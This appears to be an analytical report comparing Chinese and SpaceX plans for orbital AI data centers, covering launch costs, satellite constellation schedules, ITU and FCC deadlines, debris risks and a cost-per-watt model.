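Reusing boosters probably won't be enough to make orbital data centers cheap. Williams (2026) notes in *China Successfully Tests Reusable Long March-10B* that the rocket's second stage is expendable. At $200 per kilogram, the price Google's engineers consider necessary, a rocket carrying 10 tons would bring in only $2 million per launch. That would have to cover a new second stage, fuel, staff and booster repairs.

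Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, is meant to avoid that problem by reusing both stages. It first reached orbit on September 28, 2026, and released 26 Starlink V3 satellites. One engine on each stage shut down early, and SpaceX shortened the mission to nearly two orbits, according to Boyle (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*. On the next flight, in mid-November, it released another 26. The upper stage returned after 22.5 hours, and the launch tower caught it with mechanical arms, as Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026) reported. The booster had to ditch in the Gulf of Mexico. SpaceX has recovered each stage, but not both on the same orbital flight. China has no similar rocket close to service, and its planned equivalent, the Long March 9, should first fly in the 2030s.

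### What do Guowang and Qianfan show about schedules?

State support has not kept China's two big internet constellations on schedule, even though both have far more of it than any computing constellation.

Qianfan's operator, Shanghai Yuanxin, is effectively backed by the city's government. In 2024 it planned to have 648 satellites in orbit by the end of 2025, but it had 108 by then, or 17% of the target. To start a commercial service, the company now wants 324 by the end of 2026, which it considers enough for basic global coverage. On November 3 it launched 18 on CAS Space's Lijian-2 rocket (also called Kinetica-2), bringing the total to 274. The remaining 50 require three more launches of that size.

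Hu Haiying, who heads the development of Qianfan's satellites, wrote in January that full commercial service would take 648 satellites. Even if the company meets its new deadline, it will have 324, half the number it once planned to have a year earlier.

Guowang (GW) belongs to the state company China Satellite Network Group and is planned to have 12,992 satellites. Its 29th group went up on November 9, according to *China launches new internet satellite group* (2026). Official announcements usually give a group's number but not how many satellites it contains. ChinaTechNews probably confused the two when it reported that the 27th group had 27 satellites. Groups have generally had between 5 and 10 satellites, so the 29 groups would total between 145 and 290.

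| Network | Planned | In orbit | Share of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guowang | 12,992 | 145–290 (estimate, November 9) | 1–2% |
| Qianfan | more than 10,000 | 274 (November 3) | under 3% |

The lack of rockets explains much of the delay. Yuanxin's chairman, Zhang Qi, said in March that large, cheap reusable rockets were still in testing and that launch services were scarce. The Space Review's *State-owned enterprises and commercial space in China* attributes the delay to technical problems as well as rocket shortages. Only a few Chinese rocket models could carry 18 Qianfan satellites at once, and they also had to launch satellites for other networks.

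Satellite internet launches have sped up. Qianfan added 166 satellites between the start of 2026 and November 3, more than in all previous years combined. Guowang launched four groups between September 23 and November 9, about one every 16 days. But these faster launches don't necessarily help computing companies, which need the same rockets and have a weaker claim to them. The 15th Five-Year Plan specifically calls for faster deployment of satellite internet.

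### What do filings for 200,000 satellites reserve?

In late December 2025, Chinese organizations filed plans for about 200,000 satellites with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies. Two networks, CTC-1 and CTC-2, account for most of them, with 96,714 satellites each. A newly founded radio spectrum institute in Xiong'an filed the plans for both.

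A filing describes a network's orbits and the radio frequencies it would use. It gives the network priority over those filed later, but does not reserve a physical place in low Earth orbit. This priority can be valuable even if the network doesn't exist yet, because a competitor may have to negotiate to accommodate it.

The ITU's filing fees cover only the cost of processing and are much lower than the price of one large satellite. Applicants don't have to show that they have rockets, customers or money. Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites in 2021. The Chinese filings are therefore weak evidence of a plan to build the satellites. They also describe radio networks, so they don't show whether the satellites would carry AI chips.

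The ITU limits this kind of hoarding with deadlines. An operator has seven years to put its first satellite into service. It then needs 10% of the network in orbit after nine years, 50% after 12 and all of it after 14. If it misses one of the last three deadlines, it keeps rights only to a smaller network. For example, an operator with 5% in orbit after nine years can keep rights to at most half of its planned satellites.

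For 200,000 satellites filed at the end of 2025, the schedule would be:

| Deadline (end of year) | Satellites in orbit | Average needed per year since the last deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 1 | under 1 |
| 2034 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 2037 | 100,000 | 26,700 |
| 2039 | 200,000 | 50,000 |

Completing the filings over 14 years would require an average of about 14,300 satellites a year, at least 14 times the forecast for 2027. With 18 on each rocket, that is almost 800 launches a year. Satellites in low orbit last only about five years, so maintaining a fleet of 200,000 would take 40,000 new ones a year, or more than 2,200 launches. Larger rockets would reduce the number of launches, but probably not enough to make the full plan realistic.

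Guowang faces deadlines under the same rules much sooner. China filed for it in 2020, so about 1,300 satellites have to be in orbit by 2029 to keep the full network it filed for. At about nine satellites per group, the recent pace is around 200 a year. Guowang needs nearly twice that to meet the 2029 deadline, and reaching 50% by 2032 would then take about 1,700 a year.

### Crowding and debris

If satellites move independently in the same band of orbits, doubling their number produces about four times as many close approaches. Kathleen Curlee, a space analyst at Georgetown University, told Goldman that large fleets would need to avoid collisions automatically. Operators can keep their own satellites apart by design, but they also have to exchange accurate positions and planned maneuvers with rivals, including between China and the United States.

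Dead satellites and debris stay in orbit longer at higher altitudes. At around 500 km, thin air drags most dead satellites down within several years. At 700 to 800 km, where Orbital Chenguang wants to build its data centers, they can stay up for decades or longer. One layer of Guowang flies at 1,145 km, where debris lasts for many centuries.

The region around 800 km is already one of the most debris-filled in low Earth orbit. China destroyed one of its own weather satellites not far above that altitude in a 2007 weapons test, and an American and a Russian satellite collided there in 2009. In August 2024, the upper stage that had delivered the first 18 Qianfan satellites broke into more than 300 trackable pieces at about the same altitude.

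Orbital data centers would be unusually large, which raises their risk of being hit. One gigawatt would need 4 to 5.6 square kilometers of solar panels. If 1% of a fleet of 10,000 satellites failed before they could steer themselves down, 100 large dead satellites would remain among the working ones. Even if every satellite were retired as planned, replacing a gigawatt of capacity every five years would burn up at least 6,800 tons of old spacecraft a year in the atmosphere, based on Turyshev's weights. Scientists are still studying how the resulting metal particles affect the ozone layer.

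### From price per kilogram to cost per watt

The cost of launching a data center depends on two numbers:

launch cost per watt = satellite mass per watt × launch price per kilogram

At Turyshev's lower estimate of 34 kg per kilowatt, a gigawatt of computing would weigh 34 million kg. Launching it at $1,000 per kilogram would cost $34 billion, or $34 per watt.

Current Chinese prices are higher than that. In 2025, Qianfan's operator offered at most 1.336 billion yuan to launch 94 satellites. If each weighs about 300 kg, that comes to roughly 47,000 yuan, or $7,000, per kilogram. Zhang Yushuo reports that China's next generation of reusable rockets should bring the price down to about 20,000 yuan ($2,960) per kilogram, close to the Falcon 9's current price of $3,000. SpaceX's cost per launch is lower than the price it charges customers, which gives it an advantage when it launches its own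 satellites.

Google's Suncatcher paper proposes about $200 per kilogram as the launch price at which data centers in orbit could start to compete with those on the ground. Its example is a Starlink satellite that weighs 575 kg and supplies an estimated 28 kilowatts. Launching it at that price would cost $115,000, or about $4,100 per kilowatt. Spread over five years, that is around $820 per kilowatt a year, which falls within the $570 to $3,000 a year that American data centers pay for each kilowatt of power.

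That comparison includes the cost of the launch but not of the satellite. Xue Xiaobu, who chairs a satellite company in Qingdao, told Zhang Yushuo's roundtable that a traditional one-ton communications satellite costs 200 to 300 million yuan ($28 million to $42 million). The industry wants to cut this to tens of millions of yuan soon, and to single-digit millions later, by using standard parts and methods from electric car factories.

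The table below adds up the costs for one watt of computing over five years, roughly the life of both a satellite and a generation of AI chips. Every row except the fourth uses 34 kg per kilowatt. For the two targets that Xue gave as ranges, the table uses 30 million and 5 million yuan per ton. Chips cost $24 per watt throughout the table, based on 72 Nvidia chips at $40,000 each in a 120-kilowatt rack.

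| Case | Launch | Satellite | Chips | Total per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China today: $7,000/kg, traditional satellite | $238 | $952 | $24 | $1,214 |
| China's next targets: $2,960/kg, 30 million yuan per ton | $101 | $151 | $24 | $276 |
| Google's threshold: $200/kg, 5 million yuan per ton | $7 | $25 | $24 | $56 |
| The same, at SpaceX's promised 14 kg per kilowatt | $3 | $10 | $24 | $37 |

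On the ground, the total is about $32 per watt over five years. Electricity at eight cents per kilowatt-hour costs $3.50, or about $4 with cooling. The building and its electrical equipment cost around $12 per watt but last at least 15 years, so five years' use comes to another $4. The chips again cost $24.

The first row overstates the cost of a mass-produced satellite, since traditional communications satellites carry costly radio equipment. But launch alone, at $238 per watt, costs about 30 times as much as five years of power and buildings on the ground. The second row is a fairer estimate of what China could achieve in the next few years, at almost nine times the cost on the ground.

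In the third row, where launch is cheap, the rocket accounts for only $7 of the $56. Even if launches were free, a data center in orbit would still cost over 50% more than one on the ground. Cooling alone could cancel most of the savings on power and buildings. Zhang Yalin of the chipmaker Enflame estimates that cooling makes up close to 30% of the cost of building a computing satellite, which would be about $7.50 per watt in this case.

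To break even, a company would have to build and launch the satellite for $8 per watt. At 34 kg per kilowatt, that is $235 per kilogram. A launch price of $200 per kilogram would leave $35 for the spacecraft itself, only a few times what a cheap electric car costs per kilogram. At 14 kg per kilowatt, the company would have about $370 per kilogram left for the spacecraft, or 2.5 million yuan per ton, which is within the industry's long-term target. Lighter satellites would help as much as cheaper rockets, because they save on construction as well as launch.

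The model is simple and leaves out interest, insurance, ground stations and chips that fail early. Most of these would make orbit look worse. For example, technicians can replace a broken chip in a data center on the ground. The model also leaves out the cost of delays on the ground.

### When could the costs match?

Elon Musk said in January 2026 that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. Outside experts generally expect it to take longer. Isidore's *Elon Musk’s bold new plan to put AI in orbit* reports that Deutsche Bank's analysts estimate orbital data centers will come close to the cost of those on the ground "well into the 2030s." The analysts see engineering problems but no physical barrier. The article doesn't give the launch price or satellite weight behind the estimate, so the estimate is hard to compare with other forecasts.

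Zhang Yushuo reports that many institutions expect the $200 launch price between 2030 and 2035. In the cost model, that price would make costs equal only if satellites were very light and cheap, so equal costs would probably come later. SemiAnalysis estimates that orbit costs 4.4 times as much with current technology, which falls between the second and third rows of the table. SemiAnalysis probably assumes cheaper satellites than China can build now.

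Goldman's experts disagree mostly about how fast companies can scale up. Jeff Thornburg, who led the development of SpaceX's Raptor engine, expected in February that a working system would take at least three to five years, with mass production after 2030. Curlee doesn't think even 2035 is possible. Josep Miquel Jornet, an engineering professor at Northeastern University, expects a few satellites that together resemble a tiny data center.

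Optimists reply that launch prices fall as companies fly more. Google's engineers assume that prices drop about 20% each time the total mass launched doubles. At that rate, SpaceX would have to fly Starship about 180 times a year to reach $200 by around 2035. That seemed unlikely in February, when Starship had never reached orbit. Since then, Starship has reached orbit twice, and SpaceX has brought an upper stage back to its launch tower. This strengthens the optimists' case, but SpaceX is still far from flying Starship 180 times a year.

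The same curve gives a much less hopeful result for China. If the price falls 20% with each doubling of the total mass launched, going from $2,960 to $200 takes about 12 doublings, or more than 4,000 times the mass launched by the time Chinese rockets reach the first price. Gradual improvement won't get China there in any reasonable time, so it would need a new kind of rocket, most likely a fully reusable one.

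The other reply is that orbital data centers avoid the wait for a grid connection. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, expects them to be in regular use in three to five years because demand for power is growing faster than supply. This could persuade an American company to pay more than $32 per watt. The argument is weaker in China, where orbital data centers would also take scarce rockets away from the internet constellations.

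## How does the Chinese effort compare with SpaceX's?

China has about 40 satellites in orbit that carry computers for AI work, while SpaceX has not yet launched a satellite built for computing. But SpaceX is ahead in most of what it takes to build big ones. It raised about $75 billion on the stock market in 2026, launches more rockets than all of China and has a license for up to a million computing satellites. It expects to launch the first at the end of 2027. That satellite could supply about as much power for computing as Orbital Chenguang aims to get from its whole first constellation by the same date.

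### SpaceX's year

On January 30, 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million satellites for data processing. SatNews (2026) reported that the satellites would use near-continuous sunlight to avoid the power and cooling limits of data centers on the ground. The FCC (2026) opened the application to public comment five days later, in a notice that quoted SpaceX's description of the project as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization." The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev defined such a civilization as one that captures all the energy of its star. A million of SpaceX's AI1 satellites, at 120 kilowatts each, would use about one part in three quadrillion of the Sun's output.

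On February 2, three days after its FCC application, SpaceX announced its merger with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok. Catenaa's *FCC Reviews SpaceX Orbital AI Plan* (2026) gives these events in the reverse order. The merger gave SpaceX its own AI model and very large data centers on the ground.

SpaceX presented its AI1 satellite on June 8 and plans a factory to mass-produce the satellites. The company went public the same month. CBS News' *SpaceX set to release its first earnings report as a public company* describes a record-setting listing that made Musk the world's first trillionaire, followed by a "stuttering" share price.

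SpaceX warned investors that computing in orbit is unproven and may never be profitable, according to Via Satellite's *Daily News Feed* (2026), which cites Reuters. The warning is more cautious than the company's advertising and contrasts sharply with Musk's January forecast that orbit would soon be the cheapest place for AI. But public companies have to disclose such risks, so the warning is weak evidence that SpaceX's managers doubt the plan.

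By the autumn, AI was SpaceX's largest business. The company's third-quarter revenue was $14.6 billion, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and it made its first profit since the listing (Boucher, 2026, *SpaceX Q3 2026*). AI brought in $7.6 billion of that revenue. Gerut (2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*) attributes the growth to computing leases, the purchase of the coding tool Cursor, Grok, and reported deals with Anthropic and Google. SpaceX has renamed its AI division "Super Intelligence" (Jewett, 2026, *Starlink Growth Slows as AI Takes the Lead at SpaceX*).

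The results show that SpaceX already has customers who rent computing in bulk, which no Chinese satellite company has reported. All of this computing takes place on the ground, so it isn't evidence that orbital data centers would make money.

SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, expects the first AI1 satellites to launch at the end of 2027, Yicai reports. Before that, the company wants to test computing hardware on Starlink satellites. That order makes sense because those satellites already have power, laser links and a control center, and little would be lost if a chip failed.

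The biggest news since the license came on December 1, when Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a version of its Vera Rubin rack that it is designing with SpaceX for use in orbit. The system has 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors and takes up a third of the usual space, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit*. Its first launch is due in 2027. Nvidia wants other space companies to build on the same design, so SpaceX will not have exclusive use of it.

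### What did the FCC approve?

On November 25, 2026, the FCC approved the constellation, which SpaceX now calls Starmind. GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) lists four deadlines from the FCC's order, and SpaceX can lose the license if it misses any of them. A satellite counts toward a deadline only when it is working in its assigned orbit.

The other columns show what each deadline would mean if every satellite matched AI1's June design, which averages 120 kilowatts of computing power and weighs about 2.1 tons. The figures are based on a Starship carrying 100 tons and on SpaceX doing no more than the license requires before each deadline.

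| Deadline (November 25) | Satellites in operation | Computing power | Starship flights a year since the last deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 1 | 120 kW | under 1 |
| 2035 | 100,000 | 12 GW | 1,050 |
| 2038 | 500,000 | 60 GW | 2,800 |
| 2040 | 1,000,000 | 120 GW | 5,250 |

SpaceX can make the 2035 deadline easier to meet by starting early. If it started at the end of 2027, it would have to launch about 12,500 satellites a year on about 260 Starship flights. Starship has reached orbit twice so far. If each satellite lasts five years, keeping a million in operation would take another 4,200 flights a year for replacements.

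These deadlines fall after seven, nine, 12 and 14 years, the same intervals as the ITU's deadlines for China's 200,000 filed satellites. Both that number and SpaceX's million are upper limits, and SpaceX needs to have only one satellite operating by 2033. Yicai points out that operators sometimes request more satellites than they intend to launch, to keep their options open.

Satellite disposal is the main unsettled issue. SpaceX's application covered altitudes from 500 to 2,000 km. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* gives a range of 500 to 1,002 km for the approved system, which has six altitude bands. The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan for the two bands below 600 km. The other four start at 686 km or higher, and SpaceX can't use them until the FCC modifies the license based on a final debris plan.

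The FCC normally requires satellites at these altitudes to reenter within five years after their missions end. SpaceX asked for the option of moving some of the higher ones into disposal orbits around Earth or into orbit around the Sun. The FCC put off a decision on that request.

The higher bands matter because the sunny dawn-dusk orbit is typically at 700 to 1,200 km. A lower satellite can follow the same line between day and night, but it spends more time in Earth's shadow at some times of year, and drag from thin air on its large panels slows it. SpaceX can start with the license it has, but probably needs the higher bands to get close to a million satellites.

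The license does not regulate computing. Starmind would send its data by laser through the Starlink network, and the FCC granted radio frequencies only as a backup for tracking and controlling the satellites. SpaceX must stop transmitting if it causes harmful interference, and it cannot demand protection from other operators' interference. Twice a year, it must report how many satellites are in orbit, how many have reentered and how often it acted to avoid a collision. With these reports, outsiders will have better data on Starmind than on any Chinese computing constellation.

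### Who objected?

The FCC received more than 1,500 comments, according to Yicai. Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society asked it to reject the application. Between them, they raised concerns about interference, crowded orbits, debris and environmental damage. Amazon's internet satellites would share low Earth orbit with Starmind. But Amazon and Viasat also compete with Starlink, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, owns a rocket company with a similar project.

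The astronomers have no such commercial interest. The society says larger satellites in higher orbits would look very bright for more of the night, according to MPR News' *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026). It also worries about infrared telescopes, which detect heat. AI1 would emit about 150 kilowatts of infrared light at peak load, so this concern applies more to computing satellites than to ordinary ones.

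SpaceX answered the critics in March with its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), which presents the system as a way to meet "surging demand for AI computing capacity." The FCC agreed that the satellites would serve the public interest and found that they comply with its debris rules. It dismissed the environmental objections as outside its authority, so it did not consider the effect of burning thousands of tons of satellites in the atmosphere.

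The astrophysicist Adam Becker told the Associated Press that a million computing satellites are "a fantasy", citing the difficulty of shedding heat in a vacuum. But he conceded that many smaller satellites could together carry enough cooling equipment, at great expense and difficulty. His objection is therefore mostly about cost, which is a more serious problem than cooling.

### Other American projects

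Blue Origin, Bezos's rocket company, asked the FCC in March 2026 for permission to launch more than 50,000 satellites for orbital data centers, a plan it calls Project Sunrise. It has not announced any launches for the project. Its large New Glenn rocket first reached orbit in January 2025, and a New Glenn booster landed that November, so Blue Origin could one day launch its own satellites, as SpaceX does.

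Google has flown one of its AI chips on another company's satellite. By early 2027, it plans to launch two prototype satellites with the Earth-imaging company Planet to test the chips and the laser links for the tight satellite clusters that Google's engineers have proposed. Google hopes to compete with SpaceX in orbit, but it is also a SpaceX customer if the reported deal between them is right.

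Starcloud launched its first satellite in November 2025 with a single Nvidia H100 chip, which it used to run a language model and train a very small one. The H100 is rated at about 2 petaFLOPS at 8-bit precision, while ADA Space's Libra satellite is rated at 32.

### Where do the two sides stand?

| Measure | Chinese programs | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Computing satellites in orbit | 32 to 40 in the main programs, plus several others | None |
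| Power per satellite | Up to about 10 kW, flying | 120 kW in the June design, 160–210 kW in October's; not yet flying |
| Chips | Some Chinese processors; origin undisclosed for the most powerful satellites | 72 Nvidia chips per satellite |
| Launch | About 93 launches a year at the 2026 pace; two boosters recovered, none reported reflown | About 165 Falcon 9 launches in 2025; boosters reused since 2017 |
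| Money | $8.4 billion in credit for Orbital Chenguang; much smaller sums paid in | About $75 billion from the listing; $14.6 billion in quarterly revenue |
| Next target | 200 kW in orbit by the end of 2027 | First AI1 by the end of 2027 |
| Long-term target | 1 GW by 2030 (CASC) or 2035 (Orbital Chenguang) | Up to 1 million satellites by 2040 |
| Customers | Research groups and satellite operators; disaster agencies as a hoped-for market | AI companies on the ground; none reported for orbit |

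The funding is hard to compare because SpaceX has not published a budget for Starmind and can also spend its $75 billion on rockets, Starlink or data centers on the ground. But SpaceX's AI business alone took in almost as much in three months as Orbital Chenguang can borrow in total. SpaceX can also spend its money without asking a bank to approve each loan.

Neither side has built the hardware for a large data center yet. The Chinese have finished dozens of small satellites and are learning how well their chips, radiators and software hold up. SpaceX has a design, a chip partner and a planned factory, but none of the recent reports describes a finished AI1.

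Counting only computing satellites also leaves out SpaceX's greatest strength, its experience with Starlink. SpaceX operates more than 10,000 Starlink satellites. If only half are v2 minis, which Google's engineers estimate at 28 kilowatts each, those alone have about 140 megawatts of solar power. All the Chinese computing satellites with published ratings together use roughly 40 kilowatts. SpaceX has therefore already mass-produced solar panels, laser links and steering systems on the scale a megawatt data center would need. It has not shown that it can cool and maintain a full rack of AI chips in orbit.

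The end of 2027 will be a good time to compare the two efforts, because AI1 and the first stage of Orbital Chenguang are both due around then. Both could easily be late. Orbital Chenguang still needs nearly all of its planned 200 kilowatts. SpaceX has to finish a new satellite, and Musk's companies often miss their deadlines. But SpaceX would need only one or two satellites to reach 200 kilowatts, so if it misses the date, the cause is more likely to be a delay of a few months than a shortage of rockets.

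### One company or many?

SpaceX owns the rocket, the satellite, the laser network and an AI model, while China's programs divide these parts among dozens of organizations. The Beijing alliance and the national committees try to make up for this with common standards and shared test sites.

The best argument for a single company is that the parts of an orbital data center depend on each other. A chip that tolerates more heat allows a smaller radiator, which makes the satellite lighter, so each rocket can carry more of them. SpaceX can pay extra for such a chip because it also saves on the launch. If four companies make these parts, the chip maker bears the cost of a new design and the others get most of the benefit. They can share the savings through contracts, but they would have to agree on how large the savings will be, which is hard because nobody has built such a satellite before.

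Profit margins also compound along a supply chain. Suppose a server maker, a satellite builder and an operator buy from each other, and each adds 20% to its costs. The customer then pays 73% more than the cost of the work, while one company doing all three jobs could add 20% only once. SpaceX can also use its own satellites for Grok, so it doesn't have to find an outside customer before the first launch.

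But owning its rockets doesn't lower what SpaceX pays for AI chips, which it buys from Nvidia. Once launches are cheap and satellites light, those chips would make up about two-thirds of the cost of computing in orbit.

The best argument for involving many companies is that nobody yet knows which design will work. Chinese satellites are already testing different radiators, cooling systems and processors. If one approach fails, the others can continue. SpaceX depends heavily on Starship, so an accident that grounded the rocket for a year could delay all of Starmind.

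Chinese industry has succeeded this way before with solar panels. Many competing companies, with help from local governments, drove down prices, and China now makes over 80% of the world's supply. This kind of cooperation has already produced some computing satellites, such as those ADA Space launched in October.

The solar industry had an easier task, though. Its companies could sell panels one at a time to customers worldwide, and a better panel was useful right away, whereas a better radiator for a gigawatt data center has no buyer until someone builds the rest of the data center. Standards can help companies combine their parts, but they can also commit them to a poor design too early. They do not create more launches, and neither the Alliance nor the committees can decide who gets the next rocket.

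SpaceX's model looks stronger for replacing data centers on the ground, because every part has to become cheap at the same time. China's model may be at least as good for satellites that analyze their own images. Satellite makers could buy a standard computer for their existing designs, and a shared test service would save each of them from flying its own test mission.

The contrast is also only partial. Nvidia plans to offer its space computer to other companies, which could create an American supply chain with common parts. In China, CASC builds both rockets and satellites and wants its own gigawatt of data center capacity in orbit. It resembles SpaceX more than the Alliance does, though it has no AI model and has never flown the same rocket twice.

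### Is this a race?

The two efforts are only partly a race, because most of the participants have different goals. Most Chinese experts want space computing mainly for satellite data, for example to detect fires, while SpaceX wants to sell computing to users on Earth, for example to run chatbots.

Like SpaceX, Orbital Chenguang and CASC want gigawatts of data center capacity in orbit. But a gigawatt would take only about 8,300 AI1 satellites, less than 1% of the number SpaceX may launch, and the Chinese government has not adopted the target as national policy. The industry ministry has called for steady and orderly growth, which suggests it does not see this as a race.

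The two sides compete for some things they both need, such as priority in the use of radio frequencies. Both militaries want to find ships and missiles faster. Success would also bring orders for rockets, and a company that flies more often can usually lower its costs.

The risk of collisions also grows if both sides hurry. Orbital Chenguang plans to fly at 700 to 800 km, and the higher bands SpaceX wants lie between 686 and 1,002 km, so the two fleets could end up at the same altitudes. Debris from a collision there would threaten both fleets.

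Many of those involved benefit from talk of a race. It helps SpaceX when officials present its license as a national interest, as FCC chairman Brendan Carr did when he approved it: "America is leading the world into the era of super intelligence." This makes objections about telescopes or debris look like obstacles to a national goal. Chinese institutes and startups can point to SpaceX when they ask for money, just as American companies can point to China. Nvidia gains from any plan that needs more of its chips, and news sites gain readers.

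Arguing for a slower pace is harder if China's aim is to keep up with SpaceX than if it is to build useful satellites. Xie Ying, for example, advises China not to copy Musk's plan yet. Small test satellites are a reasonable compromise, and they are most of what China has built. It also has a few gigawatt plans, but these exist only on paper.
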